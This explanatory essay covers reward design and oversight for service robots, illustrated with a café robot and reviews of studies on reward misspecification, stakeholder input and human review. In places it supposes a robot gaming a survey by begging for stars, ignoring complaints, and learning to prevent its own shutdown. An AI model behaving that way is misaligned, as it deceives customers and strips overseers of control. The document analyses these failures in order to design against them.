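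Vamplew and colleagues discuss scoring rules that distinguish such cases. They treat each person's satisfaction as a separate aim, $v_i$. The generalised Gini function sorts the $d$ people from worst off to best off and gives the worst off the most weight. The Nash function multiplies everyone's satisfaction together:

$$\text{Nash} = (v_1 \times v_2 \times \dots \times v_d)^{1/d}$$

The Nash score is 0.65 if the robot always pressures the same two nurses and 0.7 if it spreads the pressure equally. A Gini function with weights in the ratio 5:4:3:2:1 gives 0.6 and 0.7, respectively.

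A deeper objection is that one person's 0.4 may not mean the same as another's, and that neither is comparable with the owner's money. The Nash function partly avoids this problem because rescaling one person's scores does not change how it ranks policies. If one nurse's scores were all halved, every policy's Nash score would shrink by the same proportion. Designers could also maximise $M \times S$ to combine the owner's money with her customers' satisfaction without choosing an exchange rate between them. The robot would then always attend, since that policy gives the highest product, 4 × 0.9 = 3.6.

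Multiplying the aims avoids choosing a weight, but somebody still has to decide what counts as zero, which is also a value judgement. If the owner first subtracted 3 a visit for rent, the product would become $(3 - 2p)(0.4 + 0.5p)$, which is highest when the robot attends on only 35% of visits.

Vamplew and colleagues also suggest letting the people affected choose a policy by consultation or vote, though they concede that this takes time and that voting systems have well-known flaws. They add that most current methods are efficient only for a few aims, typically two to four, while a canteen might have hundreds of customers. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues are more hopeful about priority orders. They found that learning time grew more slowly than the number of aims, but they measured this on small, randomly generated problems.

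### Every added term is another proxy

None of these methods makes satisfaction measurable. If the owner had to use the counter survey instead, a robot that coaxes customers into giving it stars would meet the floor while still earning 6 a visit, and the shadow price would be zero. An owner who sees the shadow price suddenly fall to zero should therefore check whether service has improved or the robot is only getting higher survey scores.

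Researchers' main reply is that separate aims are easier to correct. Hayes and colleagues imagine software that controls city traffic and has reducing pollution as one of its aims. A map of the results shows high pollution around a school, so the designers split that aim in two, one for the city as a whole and one for sensitive places such as schools and hospitals. The average pollution figure does not show the problem, so the designers can add the missing aim only because someone looked at the map.

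## How can designers find what a reward leaves out and keep it right in use?

The traffic designers learned from the results which aim their reward had left out. Finding such a gap before the system runs is hard, even when the task is tiny and everyone knows the goal. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour each to write a reward for a simulated agent. Most were PhD students at US research universities, and seven were advanced undergraduates.

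The agent moves around a small grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and each meal relieves its hunger for one step. After a drink, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. An obvious correct choice was to give a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it.

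Even so, 16 of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. In the easy layouts, with food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right policy, but only 14 did when food and water were in opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to how participants thought about reward. 83% of them ranked the four states from worst to best and used the ranking as the reward. One participant gave −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty only, 0.3 for hungry only and 1 for neither. These values rank the states sensibly, but a learning algorithm adds rewards up. An agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 on most steps and avoids a long, thirsty walk, so its best policy is to drink forever and never eat. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

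A café designer could easily do the same. If she thinks friendly conversation is good and gives the robot 0.1 for every second of it, a minute of small talk earns 6, as much as a whole visit in which the robot presses the customer. When there is no queue, the robot will keep people talking for as long as it can.

The other common fault was overfitting, which here means that a reward works well with the algorithm its designer used but badly with others. Booth and colleagues looked for it among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final reward worked in at least the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one algorithm, one participant's discarded reward produced a total of about 138,000 steps without hunger during training, while the final reward produced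 about 1,000.

The team also ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of 0.07). An owner who raises the discount factor to make her robot plan further ahead therefore has to test the rest of the reward again.

The study covers one artificial task, and an hour is a short time. But unlike the café owner, the participants could watch the true measure of success on a graph while they worked.

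### From aims to a reward

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a procedure to replace this trial and error. The procedure starts with a list of everything people want from the task. The designer asks why each item matters, then keeps asking the same about each answer until she reaches aims that people value for their own sake. In their driving example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways of saving time.

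The designer then looks for outcome variables, measurable quantities that stand in for those aims. For the café, the first two steps might produce this table.

| Who | First request | Fundamental objective | Outcome variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Sell more pastries | Long-run profit | Margin per customer over three months |
| Customer | Stop offering me things | A drink she likes, without pressure | Offers made after a refusal; next-day survey score |
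| Barista | Don't send me all the angry people | A tolerable working day | Complaints passed to staff per shift |
| Passer-by | Don't film me | Privacy | Minutes of street video stored |

Asking why already helps the owner see that pastries are a means to profit. Marklund and colleagues' examples show what can happen when a designer rewards a means for its own sake.

Shi and Knox offer three remedies for poor measures. If an aim has no measure, the designer breaks it into more concrete parts. "A pleasant break" might become a correct order, a short wait and no offers after a refusal. If a measure isn't available during training, she substitutes something that causes it. For example, the robot can count today's wrong orders instead of waiting to see who comes back next month. If the robot could game a measure, she adds others, chosen so that it can game them all only by doing roughly what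 she wanted. The canteen owner could supplement the counter and email surveys with a log of repeated offers, which the robot can't change by begging for stars.

They also suggest that a designer who can't find any adequate measures might redefine the objective. That is sensible when the objective was vague, but nothing in the procedure prevents a designer from replacing "customers enjoy their break" with "customers get their coffee within 90 seconds".

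#### Choosing the terms

The reward usually doesn't need to include every outcome variable on the list, because some variables cause others. Shi and Knox have the designer draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect and label each variable with the cost of measuring it. A variable counts as covered if it is in the reward, or if it has causes in the diagram and all its direct causes are covered. The software then uses a standard network-flow algorithm to find the cheapest set of terms that covers everything the designer marked as important.

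Suppose satisfaction in the café depends on three causes: wrong orders (which cost 2 to measure), waiting time (1) and offers after a refusal (1). Satisfaction causes customers to return. An independent survey of satisfaction costs 6. Measuring the three causes costs 4 and covers both satisfaction and return visits, so the software picks them over the survey. If the robot's tone of voice also affects satisfaction and costs 3 to measure, measuring all four causes costs 7 and the survey is cheaper.

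If the designer forgets tone of voice, however, the software picks the three causes and treats satisfaction as covered. The method removes duplicates from a list but cannot add what is missing. Drawing the diagram can still expose some tricks, because the designer has to ask what causes a high score on the counter survey. An arrow straight from "pleads for stars" to the score shows that pleading can raise the score without improving satisfaction.

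#### Setting the weights

The reward is a weighted sum of the chosen terms, and people set the weights by answering hypothetical questions. Suppose the canteen's reward has two terms, margin and satisfaction, and the owner thinks a full point of satisfaction is worth somewhere between 0 and 20. The first question is whether she would give up a margin of 1 to raise satisfaction by 0.1. If she says no, her weight is below 10, and the next question is whether she would give up 0.5 for the same improvement. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions narrow it to a width of about 0.02. With more terms, each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms.

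The owner's answers can never contradict one another, because each question covers only the weights that her earlier answers left open. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that a mistake goes uncorrected. If the owner's true weight is 8 and she wrongly says yes to the first question, every later question concerns weights above 10, and the procedure settles just above 10. An attentive designer might notice that all her later answers favored lower weights.

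Shi and Knox prove that their algorithms are efficient, but they report no experiment or user study. The paper therefore gives no evidence that people who follow the procedure would make fewer mistakes than Booth and colleagues' participants did.

### Asking the people affected

The procedure depends on who helps write the first list. In value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s, designers consider both the people who use a system and the non-users it affects. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) applies this distinction to a companion robot for a care home. The researchers recruited 18 people who would deal with the robot directly (residents, caregivers and therapists) and five who would not (relatives and bystanders). Relatives might worry about safety, for example, and other staff would have to work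 around the robot even though they didn't use it.

Participatory design goes further by letting those people help design the robot. At an intermediate care centre in Spain, staff spent ten months with researchers deciding what a robot should do and trying out remote-controlled prototypes. They started with a general wish for help in assessing risks to patients and ended with a robot that patrolled autonomously during a two-month deployment. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026) describes another project whose team chose the site before the robot, so the site's constraints shaped both the choice of robot and its behaviour. These cases show that consultation changes a design, but it is harder to establish whether it makes the design better.

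When people give their views also matters. *Into the Wild* (2025) reports that stakeholders responded far more positively once they had seen a robot in action. People who fill in a questionnaire beforehand may be basing their answers on robots they have seen in films. A live demonstration can mislead too, because a robot that keeps learning may behave differently a month later.

#### What shop staff noticed

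A study in a Japanese bedding store shows what staff can add to the numbers. *From Metrics to Meaning* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) compared four days without a robot, four with a small talking robot at the entrance, and four with the same robot on a display stand. The numbers of people in the last four rows are calculated from the percentages the paper reports.

| | No robot | Robot | Robot on stand |
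|---|---|---|---|
| Groups passing by | 20,180 | 21,938 | 20,035 |
| Share that stopped | 0.73% | 1.50% | 2.48% |
| Share of stoppers who went in | 32.0% | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| Stoppers who went in | 47 | 66 | 47 |
| Went in straight after a clerk approached | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Had help from a clerk inside | 27 | 20 | 20 |
| Bought something | 17 | 18 | 13 |

A robot rewarded for making people stop would have learned that the stand was a great success. If the reward had instead been the share of those people who went in, the robot would have learned to attract only people who were already keen. That share fell because many more people stopped, not because fewer went in. There were too few purchases for the differences to mean much.

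The clear loss was in the clerks' part of the work, and Song and colleagues interviewed six staff to find out why. The clerks had not wanted to interrupt customers talking to the robot, and its slow replies made it hard to tell when a conversation had ended. Many of the people who stopped were children, who often satisfied their curiosity at the door. Groups of children without adults made up 3% of those who stopped when there was no robot and 40% with the stand.

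None of this was in the counts, and it suggests reward terms that a designer would probably have missed without the interviews, such as whether the robot ends a conversation when a clerk is free. The interviews can't prove that politeness kept the clerks away, but the drop from 13 to 5 and 4 fits that explanation.

### Whose answers count?

People who are consulted may still have no power over the outcome, because the owner pays for the robot, decides whom to ask and can ignore the answers. Suppose she would give up a margin of 2 for a full point of satisfaction, while the nurses in the canteen think she should give up 8. The canteen robot switches from pressing to attending at a weight on satisfaction of 4. If only the owner answers the questions, the weight is 2 and the robot presses. If her view and the nurses' count equally, the weight is 5 and the robot attends. If her view counts three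 times as much as theirs, the weight is 3.5 and the robot still presses.

The owner has some claim to the larger say, because she bears the loss if the canteen fails, while the nurses can ask for any amount of courtesy without paying for it. But we usually trust an owner's judgement because dissatisfied customers can leave, and the nurses have nowhere else to eat. It seems reasonable to let the owner set the weights where customers can easily leave, and to give the people affected a real say over minimum standards where they can't. Staff know most about the work but may lose it to the robot. That is a reason to weigh their evidence carefully, but the owner has an interest in the outcome too, and her evidence needs the same care.

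### Treating the written reward as evidence

Another approach accepts that the written reward will be wrong and limits how literally the robot takes it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward that a designer writes as evidence about the one she intended. She wrote it with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence about those situations and poor evidence about any others. Their model is

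$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*} \cdot \phi(\xi) \mid \tilde w, \tilde M\,]\big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ stands for the weights she wrote, $w^*$ for the weights she truly wants, and $\tilde M$ for the setting in which she tested the robot. $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of what the robot does, such as metres travelled on grass. The expectation measures how good the robot's behaviour in the test setting is by her true standard, and β is how skilled she is at writing rewards. A designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces behaviour she likes in the test setting. The robot's software uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely true weights from the written ones.

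In the paper's test, a designer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target over dirt paths and grass. The robot later meets lava, which she never considered. If it follows the reward as written, it drives straight through. Rewards with and without a penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on dirt and grass, so inverse reward design treats both as possible versions of what she meant. A robot that plans cautiously under this uncertainty goes around the lava.

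Suppose the café robot's test week involved only coffee and pastries, and the owner later lets it handle cancellations of the weekly coffee pass. Her true reward could be margin alone, or margin minus 10 for every cancellation the robot obstructs. Both candidates fit the test week equally well, so if they were equally likely before it, they still are afterwards. Obstructing a cancellation brings in a margin of 4 next week, which is worth 4 under the first candidate and −6 under the second, an average of −1. Cancelling the pass is worth 0, so the robot cancels it.

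The method helps much less with the café's original problem. A robot rewarded for the margin on each visit already presses customers during the test week. The model assumes that the designer chose the reward because it leads to good behaviour in that week, so it treats the pressing as evidence that she approves. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states a related assumption, that the designer implicitly knows the true reward. An owner who doesn't know what her customers mind can't supply that reward, even indirectly.

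Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, since many participants' rewards were right in some layouts and wrong in others. Yet five of the 30 rewards failed even in the easy layouts, where the method would have relied on them. A cautious robot also can't tell a harmless novelty from a harmful one, so it might refuse to sell a new oat milk until somebody tells it to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that an uncertain robot could also ask for help.

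### Features the robot does not have

A robot can learn its reward from other evidence, such as demonstrations, corrections or people's choices between two recordings. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 100 papers and examined a difficulty that all these methods share. The robot learns in terms of the features it represents, which may not include the ones people use to judge its behaviour. For example, when a robot carries a mug of coffee, its owner may care how close the mug passes to her laptop. If the robot represents only speed and the angle of the mug, it will attribute her corrections to those features.

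Suppose customers like the café robot best when it speaks quietly, but its software records only waiting times and offers. The robot speaks quietly mostly when the café isn't busy, and service is also fast then. The algorithm therefore attributes customers' satisfaction to speed, so at lunchtime the robot rushes everyone and still talks loudly.

Bobu and colleagues define how well the two sets of features match:

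$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum \lVert F^{\top}\phi_R - \phi_H \rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda \dim(\Phi_R)$$

The first part measures how accurately a linear formula $F$ can recover the person's features, $\phi_H$, from the robot's, $\phi_R$, over all the situations they might meet. The second part penalises the robot for tracking too many features, because irrelevant ones can lead it to false conclusions. No formula can recover the loudness of the robot's voice from waiting times and offers, so the café robot scores badly however many ratings it collects.

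Raw camera and microphone data would contain the missing feature, but the robot would need a huge and varied set of examples to find it. Hand-written features need fewer examples, but the people who write them leave things out. Bobu and colleagues conclude that better structure improves alignment but takes more human effort. For the café, the easiest way to find the missing feature may be a conversation in which a customer mentions the noise.

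#### Good scores for bad rewards

Researchers usually test reward learning on simulated people whose true reward weights they know. Some measure how close the learned weights are to the true ones, often by the angle between them. Others measure how much true reward the robot's behaviour earns, as a share of the maximum possible. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) shows that both measures can mislead.

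In the canteen example, suppose the true weight on satisfaction is 5, so the robot should attend. One algorithm learns a weight of 3.9 and another learns 7. The robot with a weight of 3.9 presses everyone, because 3.9 is below the switching point of 4. The robot with a weight of 7 attends as it should, even though its weight is further from the true one in distance and, very slightly, in angle.

Measuring the reward earned avoids this mistake in one setting, but the result may not carry over to the next. In a café where pressing earned only 5 a visit, the switching point would be 2. The robot with a weight of 3.9 would attend there and score 100%, but it would press everyone once the owner moved it to the canteen.

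Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that weights can point almost exactly in the right direction and still lose any amount of reward, and that a near-perfect score in training guarantees nothing in testing. They also compared the measures on three simulated tasks, one of them based on a robot arm that serves drinks. The average correlation between the reward earned and the angle separating the weights from the correct ones was between 0.41 and 0.45. Reward in training correlated more strongly with reward in testing for the drinks robot (0.80) than for the other two tasks (0.44 and 0.48). An owner should therefore ask to see the robot's behaviour in several settings like her own.

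### Limiting change and revising the reward

Even careful designers will probably install an incomplete reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved how much harm such a reward can do, also analyse two remedies. For these, they add the assumptions that utility is concave and the resource limit is convex. This roughly means that as improvements accumulate, further ones never become more valuable or require fewer resources.

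Suppose the café robot divides twelve units of effort among speed, accuracy and warmth, and customers' utility is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. The reward counts speed and accuracy but not warmth.

| | Speed | Accuracy | Warmth | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 9 | 2 | 5.41 |
| Robot optimises the reward freely | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 |
| Robot must keep warmth at 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5.89 |
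| Best possible | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.00 |

The first remedy, shown in the third row, is for the robot to leave every attribute outside the reward exactly as it was. If the reward also values the other attributes correctly, any rise in the reward is an equal rise in utility. However, someone has to tell the robot what to leave alone, and the attributes missing from a reward are often those nobody thought of. Some researchers limit the robot's overall effect on the world instead, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably. Leaving attributes unchanged also preserves whatever was wrong with them at the start, here a shortage of warmth.

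In the second remedy, people review the state of the world at regular intervals and keep the reward, replace it or switch the robot off. A robot that, for a trivial gain, ruined an attribute the reward leaves out could do unlimited damage before the first review, so the best guarantee would come from switching it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the attributes it is meant to raise.

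The owner should then reward the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, which in the example are speed and warmth. The robot shifts effort to them from accuracy, and after five units all three attributes are at 4, the best possible state. If she leaves the reward unchanged, the robot continues until accuracy is zero and utility is 4.90. Because a reward that is right at the start becomes harmful later, the robot must shift effort slowly compared with the time between her reviews. If it moved nine units before she checked, all the gain would be lost.

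In general, neither remedy alone guarantees the best outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining them does, if at each review people let the robot trade only between the attribute that currently matters most and the one that matters least, while it holds everything else constant. The proof depends on people being able to see every attribute and know its value to them. The café owner can't see satisfaction, so the quality of her reviews depends on her other sources of information.

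### Checks that the robot does not learn from

The most useful source is a measure kept out of the reward. If the next-day email survey plays no part in the canteen robot's training, the robot has no incentive to raise the survey score, and a gap between that score and the counter score suggests a problem. By the usual statistical standards, an owner would need only about ten replies from before a change and ten from after it to detect a fall in the share of satisfied customers from 90% to 40%. To detect a fall from 90% to 85%, she would need about 680 from before and 680 from after.

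A check can lose its independence even if no algorithm trains on it. If the owner tries twenty versions of the software and keeps the one with the best email score, she is optimising that score herself. She would then need another check, perhaps a few conversations with customers each month.

Trials have to last long enough for customers to leave, and they should measure how many customers return as well as how much money the robot takes. After five weeks, the pressing robot in the café is still slightly ahead on takings, but only 24% of its newcomers have come for a fifth visit, compared with 66% for the robot that attends. Results can also differ between regulars and occasional customers. In a bakery where a robot worked for six months, its recommendations had a lasting effect on people who came every week but not on others.

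Customers also need a way to complain that doesn't pass through the robot, since a robot rewarded for profit margins may learn to ignore complaints. Chung and Cakmak found that hotels wanted immediate feedback so that staff could help unhappy guests before they left, and that guests wanted to report problems without losing convenience or privacy. A printed phone number that reaches a person on duty would meet both needs.

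The person who looks after the robot in use should have the authority to stop it. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (2026) focuses on these workers, whom designers often overlook. It recommends service blueprints, which map what customers see alongside the work behind the scenes. A blueprint of the café would show who refills the beans, who deals with a customer after the robot refuses a refund, and whether that worker can switch the robot off without calling the owner. Workers will be slow to switch it off if their bonuses depend on the day's takings, or if nobody can make coffee without the robot. The switch should also work independently of the robot's software, because a robot that learns from margins earns nothing while it is off and so could learn to prevent a shutdown.

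### Does supervision cancel the saving?

Eugene Soltes, whose simulated shopkeepers refused refunds, told the Harvard Gazette that the simplest answer may be to hold managers responsible for the software they oversee. But he said many of the promised savings start to disappear if a person has to be involved in every decision.

The size of the loss depends on what the person checks. Suppose the robot takes 60 orders an hour and replaces one barista. Reviewing each order for 20 seconds would take 20 minutes an hour, a third of the labour saved. Reviewing each for a minute would use up all of it. But if the person reviews only refused refunds and cancellations, perhaps two an hour at two minutes each, the work takes four minutes. Soltes's point is much weaker against reviewing the few decisions in which the robot's reward conflicts most with the customer's interest than against approving every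 decision, where it is strong.

She could also read a random sample of orders. If the robot mistreats 2% of customers and she reviews 24 orders a day, she has a 38% chance of seeing at least one case on the first day and a 97% chance within a week. A week's delay may be tolerable for unwanted pastries but not for allergens, where the café needs a fixed rule or a person who checks every order, even if that reduces the saving.
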